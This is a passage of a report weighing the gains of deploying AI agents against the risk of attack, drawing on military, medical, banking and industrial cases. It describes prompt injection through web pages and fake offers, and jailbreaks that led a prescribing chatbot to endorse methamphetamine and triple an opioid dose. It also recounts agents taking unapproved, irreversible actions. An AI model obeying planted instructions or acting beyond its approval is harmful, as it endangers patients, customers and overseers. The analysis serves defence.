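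Finally, the calculation treats each company's losses as separate, although many companies use the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an attack. If the attacks are independent, about ten companies lose money in a typical year, and hardly ever more than 20. If one new attack works on all of them, there may be no losses for 99 years and then $1 billion at once. The average is $10 million a year in both cases. A single company might not care about the difference, but an insurer that covered all 1,000 would. One attack can also cause many losses at once within a company that uses the same model in many departments.

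### Insurance

Insurance can protect a company from a loss it couldn't survive, but it can't make a bad deployment worthwhile. Suppose an insurer agreed to pay everything above the first $1 million of each theft from the bank, with no limit on total payments. The insurer would expect to pay 5 × 9% × $19 million, or $8.55 million a year, and would have to charge at least that much to avoid losing money.

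Many policies don't mention AI, which leaves it unclear whether they cover losses from it. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that insurers are now trying to clarify this, more often by excluding AI losses than by explicitly covering them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. The exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reports that the form defines generative AI as any trained system that can create content or responses. That definition would include the bank's assistant.

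Insurers can choose whether to use the ISO form. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that other kinds of policy, including cyber policies and policies for professional errors, may still cover some AI losses. A stolen payment is a financial loss rather than an injury or damage to property, so the ISO exclusion would probably make little difference to the bank's main risk.

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that removes cover for any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". Under that wording, an insurer might refuse to pay for a theft because the assistant prepared the payment, even if a clerk had approved it. Dubose and Van Houten help policyholders recover money from insurers, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger, but the wording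 they quote is clearly very broad.

It is too early to tell how common such terms will become. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing exclusions with regulators, but that nobody would know how widely insurers used them until customers renewed their policies. One specialist it interviewed expected most kinds of cover to include some form of AI exclusion soon. A company should therefore check its policy at each renewal before counting on insurance to limit *L*.

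### The case for moving quickly

The most obvious drawback of waiting is that a company loses the benefit of adopting sooner, which is often hard to measure. Anthropic measured 25% more code changes with auto mode, but more code changes don't necessarily mean more income. The bank could get a better estimate by giving the assistant to a randomly chosen half of its payments staff for a few months. It could then compare how many invoices each half handled correctly, counting the time spent checking the assistant's work.

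Companies may also need AI to defend themselves against attackers who already use it. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of the more than 1,500 security professionals it surveyed were seeing more AI-driven threats, while few felt ready to stop them. Darktrace sells security products and ran the survey itself, and the figures reflect respondents' impressions, not counted attacks. These threats are also attacks carried out with AI, which companies face whether or not they deploy a model.

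Alex Stamos and other security leaders made a similar argument after the US government's order took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. In an open letter described by the law firm Steptoe, they complained that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". This is a good reason for the bank to let a model look for flaws in its software soon, but it doesn't support giving a model access to payments. A tool that reads only the bank's own code and reports to an engineer is exposed to little text from strangers and can't move money, so its *L* can be small even if its *B* is large.

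Another argument for speed is that employees without an approved tool may use an unapproved one. If the bank offers no assistant, a busy clerk might paste customers' emails into a personal chatbot account. The bank would then have no record of what had left its systems and no control over which companies received it. But the bank can deal with this without rushing out an agent, by giving staff a chatbot that has no access to payments.

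### The case for waiting

The case for delay is strongest when the company can't undo the harm. A bank may be able to recall a payment, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical bills to a stranger. Agents can also take irreversible actions without being attacked. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an incident that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publicised in August 2026. While carrying out a user's request, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal.

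Newer models also tend to resist attacks better, but in this example the bank gains nothing by waiting for one. Suppose a year's wait would cut each campaign's chance of success from 9% to 3%. Without a limit on payments, the bank's expected loss would fall from $9 million to $3 million, which is still more than the benefit. With the limit, it would fall from $0.45 million to $0.15 million. But the bank would have given up a year's gain of $1.55 million, less the cost of its defences, and it could have switched to the better model anyway when it came out. It would do better to adopt the version with the limit now and not adopt the version without it at all.

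That conclusion depends on the bank being able to reverse its decision easily. If it dismisses the staff who used to prepare payments, or lets other systems come to depend on the assistant, withdrawing the assistant after an attack will be harder. Waiting is also more valuable when a company can't yet limit the loss from an attack. A bank that can't reliably restrict what its assistant reads and pays shouldn't use the $1 million figure in its calculation.

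### What official guidance asks for

Security agencies put more weight on delay than the calculation does. On May 1, 2026, agencies from five countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, released joint guidance on AI agents. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It says that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

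Read literally, this rules out the bank's assistant even with the payment limit, because account records are sensitive. The agencies have reasons to be stricter than the bank's calculation would suggest. They write partly for governments and infrastructure operators, whose worst losses are hard to express in money. They also think existing tests are too unreliable to validate the security of agents, which would make any estimate of *q* doubtful.

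But the same document also gives detailed advice for riskier uses, which would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to harmless tasks. It recommends requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is needed. It also recommends increasing an agent's access in stages and withdrawing it after failures. This probably means the bank should start with tasks like answering questions about opening hours, and give the agent access to accounts and payments only after the bank has shown that the limits on the agent work.

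One of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios shows why an organisation has to repeat the calculation. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent. *L* keeps growing after the review, although nobody has decided to take a larger risk.

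The guidance also tells organisations to consider other solutions to repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks altogether. This can change the result. Suppose the bank could save $1.5 million of the $2 million with an online form in which customers type the payment details. The assistant would then add only $0.5 million, barely more than its expected loss of $0.45 million, so almost any spending on defence would make it a bad choice.

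The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has been somewhat more encouraging. In its own guidance from May 2026, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the centre expects agents to bring significant benefits in many settings, particularly for repetitive, well-understood, low-risk tasks, and advises companies to "start small" and plan for failure. On August 20, after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions, it published interim advice that formal guidance will eventually replace. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the advice tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls.

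David C had already described a simple way to set that autonomy. When a model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to what that outsider would have. A builder has no right to prepare payments from the customer's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to prepare one after reading the builder's invoice. This restriction would remove much of the assistant's value, and David C accepts that some uses won't be worth the trouble. He writes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

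American standards for agents are less advanced. NIST has published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Farmer and Abutouq, two lawyers, translate the draft into practical steps, such as adding AI systems to the company's inventory and including attacks specific to AI in its risk assessments. NIST is also preparing more detailed sets of security controls, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. These are the *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which got their present name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". At that point NIST listed a concept paper and an outline of the controls for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. A bank that waited for finished American standards would not know how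 long it had to wait.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, some of these precautions will become legal duties. The AI Act's main security rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

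The rule requires security "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no maximum attack success rate, so a company still has to make and defend a judgement much like the bank's. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* finds legal difficulties in Article 15 and in Article 55, which sets security duties for some general-purpose models, and warns that both articles may be hard to apply in light of recent machine learning research.

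*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting job applications and judging whether people qualify for credit. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as lifts. The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply and were not delayed.

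The bank's payment assistant probably isn't high-risk under these definitions, but it could become so if the bank also used it to decide who gets a loan. The recruiter's tool that scores CVs is almost certainly high-risk.

The new dates give companies a legal reason to move early. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the rules apply, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption may not last long, since companies often replace their models and a new model might count as a significant change. A company that relied on the exemption would also still face the security risk.

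### Depending on one supplier

A company can also lose access to its assistant without being attacked. When Anthropic cut off Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, sessions already running failed and new requests went to a weaker model, according to The State of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where some companies had planned to use the models to find and fix software flaws.

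The practical damage seems to have been small because the model had been on sale for only three days. Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, notes in *Total Recall* that many organisations were testing Fable 5 but most had not yet built it into their products. Gartner, a competing firm, also thought the immediate effect was limited. Both took the episode as a warning about depending on a single supplier. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would probably do far more harm.

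Losing a $2 million yearly benefit for 19 days would cost the bank only about $104,000. The cost would be much higher if nobody at the bank could still prepare payments by hand. Keeping some staff trained to do this would therefore limit the loss from a suspension. It would also help after an attack, when the bank might want to turn the assistant off itself.

Cloudmagazin (2026) pointed out that companies that had designed their software to work with several models could switch quickly, for example to Claude Opus 4.8. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, found that 81% of enterprises use three or more families of models, according to DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*. But some of these enterprises may have been unable to switch. A company might use one family for programming, another for customer service and a third for translation,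 and have no substitute ready for any of them.

Switching to a substitute model also carries security risks. Opus 4.8 was the weak point in one of Gray Swan's tests, so a bank that switched to it in a hurry might become easier to attack while its staff were busy. It also comes from the same developer as the model it would replace, so it would be no help if all of Anthropic's services failed. A model from another developer avoids that problem but gives one more company access to customers' text. The bank would need to test the substitute in advance, with the same payment limit, and might let it answer questions but not prepare payments until someone had checked it.

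An organisation may need to retest even the original model when it returns, because Fable 5's new safeguards could make a task that worked in June fail in July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reported that customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait longer than those who bought it directly.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because American export law can treat giving them access as an export to their home country. Few companies had planned for this. Steptoe suggests that under a similar order, a global firm might have to decide which employees could use a tool by their citizenship rather than their job. A bank with staff in several countries could then still have a working assistant, but the clerks who check the bank's payments might no longer be allowed to use it.

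## What have armed forces, hospitals, banks and infrastructure operators decided?

Real organisations have had to make the same choice as the bank without knowing most of the numbers in its calculation. The US defence department offered general-purpose models to its entire workforce. Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions, with doctors checking its early decisions. British banks kept AI mostly in the back office before planning trials with customers. Security agencies have advised the operators of power and water systems to keep people in charge.

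### The Pentagon's rollout

In December 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million personnel access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini came first, and versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed in August 2026. James Mazol, a senior official, said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used the site and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Only about 80,000 had used such tools in early 2025. The department's top AI officer gave a higher figure that week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), possibly because Mazol's count was older.

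The models may handle unclassified material, including *controlled unclassified information*, which is sensitive but not secret. Staff can upload documents, and Gemini can search the web through Google Search. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) presents the web searches as a way to reduce invented answers. The searches probably do reduce them, but they also add web pages written by strangers to the model's input.

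In spring 2026 the department added a tool for building agents without programming. Staff made more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The agents draft reports, describe images and analyse financial data. Users can share them with their teams, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. By mid-April staff had used the agents about 1.1 million times, an average of 11 sessions each, so many probably had one or two users. No security team could examine roughly 3,000 new agents a day by hand, so the department has to rely on limits that apply to all of them.

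A foreign intelligence service might hide instructions in a web page on a subject that military planners research. An AI agent that read the page could leave an important fact out of a staff estimate, the formal document on what an operation requires. If the agent could send data out, it could also leak the planners' files. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it, but an omission is much harder to notice than a false statement.

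Liav Caspi, a former member of Israel's military cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that a successful injection is "like having a spy in your ranks". Like David C, Caspi advises organisations to limit what an assistant can access. The US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data a model can reach. Caspi compared an attack on an organisation using Ask Sage to an insider who can't leave the room.

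Officials point to safeguards for the agents on GenAI.mil, including a formal security authorisation for unclassified work and a department team that tests how safe and reliable the agents are. The authorisation covers how the system handles the department's information, but it doesn't measure how often a planted instruction would work. The officials Breaking Defense quotes give no attack success rate.

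Training seems to have lagged behind the launch. The department promised free sessions for everyone, but people inside it told DefenseScoop that it had not yet released comprehensive guides or formal training, apart from a ban on uploading personal data. The department moved more slowly in adding ChatGPT. It announced the plan on February 9, 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, but staff couldn't use it until late August. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports months of security testing between the two dates.

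The department also plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. Those networks are separate from the public internet, so outsiders would find it harder to send text to a model there. But stolen material would be worth far more, and intelligence analysts spend much of their time reading documents that adversaries wrote.

### The military argument for speed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for moving fast in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. In his view, forces that use new models sooner learn sooner what works and can then update their systems faster than an enemy can adapt, while a force that waits for better safeguards falls behind and may stay behind. He therefore told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

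*Alignment* normally refers to how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend, so Hegseth's comparison leaves out enemy interference. The published strategy doesn't mention prompt injection or any other attack on the department's own models, though it has a classified annex. An army that adopts AI early may lose some of the advantage it hoped to gain if an opponent can steer its systems.

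The argument is also much stronger for some tasks than for others. A commander whose opponent uses AI to plan faster could lose a battle by waiting, while a logistics office that gets its report-drafting agent three months late mostly loses staff time. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, told a conference that the military can't take five to ten years to bring in something new. Delays that long are a good reason to reform the system, but they don't settle whether a few months of testing is too long.

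Hegseth's orders require the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This could improve security because newer models often resist injection better, but each new model also needs new tests. The orders also require anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data to justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. That makes it easier to build useful agents, but it also makes it harder to follow Caspi's recommendation to keep their access narrow.

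The US War Department has a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed testing and security authorisations among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks".

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability. The criticism is slightly unfair, since the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact". But logins are much easier to count than better decisions, and Hegseth wants both adoption and mission impact to guide future funding. A manager who restricted an agent for security reasons might see its usage fall and its budget cut as a result.

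Congress had already imposed some security duties that the board can't waive. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, tampering, model theft and attacks through suppliers. The department also had to review its own practices and report to Congress by August 31, 2026. The section doesn't require the department to publish the report, so the findings may never become public.

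*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the companies that build or host the Pentagon's AI systems. It also tells the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of each new requirement against how much it would slow AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect, based on Hegseth's strategy, that the Pentagon will favour speed, and they want Congress to check that it takes tampering seriously. Lawfare is more optimistic because Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it securely. Both readings are possible because Congress left most of the rules' content to the Pentagon.

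The department is rolling out AI models faster than it is required to assess them. Under another section of the act, it has until June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then GenAI.mil will have been running for two years. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. Unless the department treats GenAI.mil and everything built on it as one system, most of the 103,000 agents would probably not be assessed.

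The House Armed Services Committee's draft of next year's act includes both a programme for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The reporting programme would be especially useful, because a count of incidents would give Congress some evidence about whether the department is right to prioritise speed.

### AI prescribing in Utah

The best-documented medical case involves a telehealth company and a state government rather than a hospital. Utah can temporarily waive some of its rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. Under such a waiver, the startup Doctronic began a pilot in December 2025 in which an AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

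The system checks the patient's prescription history and asks clinical questions. If it finds a renewal appropriate, it can send the prescription straight to a pharmacy for a $4 fee, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Patients also photograph the labels of their old prescriptions (Drug Topics, 2026). Much of the system's information therefore comes from the person who wants the drug.

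Utah allows this because patients sometimes go without medicine when they can't easily get a doctor to renew it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that not taking medicine as prescribed leads to more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs. That figure greatly overstates what the pilot could save, because people also skip medicine they already have at home. But a patient who runs out of a blood pressure drug faces a real risk, so delays in renewal can harm patients as well as add to medical costs.

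Security researchers at Mindgard tested Doctronic's chatbot and told Doctronic about its weaknesses in January 2026. According to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), they gave the chatbot a made-up regulatory bulletin, which it treated as genuine. With fairly simple jailbreaks, they got it to spread vaccine conspiracy theories, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and triple a patient's dose of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported in March that the researchers said the flaws were still there.

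Doctronic replied that it takes security research seriously and that its safety programmes include "ongoing adversarial testing", according to Briefly's *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. This is a reasonable general policy, but the reply leaves open whether the fake bulletin would still work.

The test showed that a user could change what the chatbot said, but getting a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug would take more than that. If ordinary software holds the list of permitted drugs and copies the dose from the old prescription, the model can't prescribe methamphetamine, whatever it says about the drug. The fake bulletin is much more worrying if the model itself writes the drug and dose. A fake bulletin in one conversation should also affect only one patient, whereas the same text in a reference source that the system consults for everyone could affect every patient.

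Utah's agreement with Doctronic (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) requires the company to keep its security up to date and waives no cybersecurity law. The main safeguard, though, is review by doctors, which becomes lighter as the system builds up a record. In October 2026, Utah used a similar arrangement to let another company, Nolla Health, issue new prescriptions for acne. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

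| Review by doctors | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, for every patient | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| After that | Random sample of about 10% | Weekly sample |

Accounts differ on how many checks the Doctronic scheme requires. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes checks on the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore describes checks on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would mean many more. Doctors were still reviewing the system's decisions months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so early headlines about prescribing without a doctor were premature.

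In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review. Even so, the doctors disagreed with 9% of the recommendations, so it was probably sensible to keep doctors involved for longer.

### Would the doctors notice a manipulated request?

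Staged review works well for finding accidental errors. If the system makes an error about a drug, it will probably repeat it with many patients, and doctors will see some of those cases early on. But the early stages include fairly few patients. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 250, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%.

Someone who wants to manipulate the system can wait until the review becomes lighter. Nearly all of the first few hundred patients are likely to be honest, so good results from them provide little evidence of how the system would treat a dishonest one. Once doctors check only a random 10% of renewals, each manipulated renewal has a 90% chance of escaping review. After about seven successful manipulations, there would be an even chance that a doctor had seen any of them, and the pharmacy might already have dispensed all seven.

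A doctor who does see a manipulated case may not recognise it. If a patient uploads a forged label and describes matching symptoms, the doctor sees the same convincing but false evidence as the model. If doctors recognised half of the manipulated cases they saw, an attacker could succeed about 14 times before the chance of having been caught reached 50%. Checking every case in advance would make detection more likely, but a good forgery could still get through.

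An independent record would help more, because the patient can't edit it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require Doctronic to have access to each patient's health record from a traditional clinic. The usual argument is medical, since the record might show a condition the patient forgot to mention. Access would also help detect lies, because software could compare the requested drug and dose with what a doctor last prescribed. But the system would then hold more private information for an attacker to extract.

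Utah could also test the reviewers directly by having testers pose as patients and submit forged labels and false bulletins. The state could count how many the system accepted and how many of those the doctors caught. It could then loosen the review when both numbers were low enough, rather than after a fixed number of patients.

### Agents in banking

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, working with banks and technology companies, published a white paper in July 2026 on safeguards for AI agents while they are running. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the safeguards are needed because agents increasingly act faster than a person could practically intervene. The framework covers how software authorises an agent's actions, when a person has to step in, and what records the bank keeps, according to Fintech News Singapore.

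The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has also moved towards using AI to monitor AI. Its guidance accepts the limits of human oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Evidence from programming agents supports this approach, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But a message that fools the agent may also fool a monitoring model, whereas it can't change a fixed limit on payments.

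The worst plausible attack on a bank depends on whether its agents act for customers. In December 2025 NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters that they were working with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to prepare trials of agents with ordinary customers (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Such agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay more interest. An agent that compared accounts at other banks would have to read text written by outsiders, and a fraudulent savings offer could contain a prompt injection. An injection that worked on one customer's agent might work on those of thousands of the bank's other customers the same day.

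The banks are hurrying largely because a bank that launches a year after its rivals may lose customers. Customers would lose a modest amount of interest if their savings moved to a better account a year later, so the regulator has more reason than the banks to ask for a slow start. It has promised to make sure that customers' interests aren't sidelined.

Banks have said much less about the precise limits on their own agents. Singapore's DBS has begun building a central system to control the agents it uses for tasks such as preparing credit memos and serving customers. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has described plans for agents that run on their own for hours, but said longer-running agents aren't yet ready for corporate use. Limiting an agent's running time helps security because the agent reads less outside text and takes fewer actions before someone looks at its work.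 But this is a rough limit, since an agent can make a bad payment in a few seconds. A customer would learn more from a list of what the agent may read, whom it may pay and how much.

### AI in industrial control systems

Power stations, water plants and factories use computers to control valves, pumps and other machinery. Engineers call these systems *operational technology*. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

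The agencies accept that AI could make these plants more efficient and improve decisions. But they warn that a model may represent an industrial process less accurately over time, and that AI could lead to safety procedures being bypassed. According to a summary of the CISA guidance, they want operators to establish a business need before adopting AI, keep people involved in decisions and monitor the system continuously. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), written for water companies, adds that attackers are increasingly targeting industrial control systems.

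Suppose a water company used a model to recommend how much of a chemical to add. An attacker who had broken into the network could feed it false sensor readings or plant an instruction in a maintenance note. If the model only made recommendations, an engineer could compare them with a separate gauge. If the model could adjust the pumps itself, unsafe water might reach homes before anyone noticed. The company could prevent this by letting the model read copies of the data without sending commands, and keeping an independent device that stops the pumps at a fixed limit. It would then give up some of the savings that automatic control might bring.

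Official guidance is weak evidence of what operators do, and small utilities may lack the staff to follow it. Defense News describes a September exercise that is slightly more informative. The Virginia National Guard and essential services such as power companies defended their networks against an attacking AI. They lost badly, even though the organisers left the AI's traffic unencrypted so that the human defenders could see what it was doing.

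That exercise tested an attack carried out with AI, not an attack on a deployed model. It is relevant because a company that can't keep intruders off its network also can't trust the data its models read. Andre Slonopas, a National Guard member who took part in such work, concludes that utilities need cheaper AI for defence, and gives $30,000 as an example of what a licence might cost a water company. A tool that only monitors the network would be a much safer first use of AI than one that runs the pumps.

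### Where the settings differ

| Setting | Can people undo the harm? | How outside text gets in | Time for a person to check | Main cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military office work | They can correct a draft but not recall a leak | Web searches and documents | Usually hours or days | Staff time, and possibly military advantage |
| Prescription renewals | They can stop a drug, but an injury may be permanent | Patients' messages and photographs | Often days, if the patient asks early | Missed doses |
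| Banking agents | Often, if they notice quickly | Customers' messages and outside offers | Seconds, if the agent acts alone | Lost interest and lost customers |
| Industrial control | They can reset a pump but may not reverse an injury | Mainly through connected networks and suppliers | From seconds to days | Lost efficiency, if the plant already runs safely |

Some of the decisions fit these differences well. An industrial plant that already works has little to gain from rushing, and a mistake could injure people, so the agencies' caution makes sense. Utah chose prescription renewals, where a doctor has already picked the drug and there is usually time to check. The Pentagon's rollout is harder to judge. Most of the office work on GenAI.mil allows time for review, but Hegseth justified the rollout's pace with an argument about combat, where people would have much less time to catch a manipulated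 answer.

Organisations also tend to expand a deployment or loosen its checks once the first version seems to work, which can change every column of the table. The Pentagon is moving from unclassified networks to secret ones, Utah's pilot is designed to move from checking every renewal in advance to checking a sample afterwards, and British banks are moving from back-office work to customers' savings. A good record at the earlier stage is useful evidence that staff can operate the system but much weaker evidence about attacks at the later stage, as when a bank raises its payment limit.
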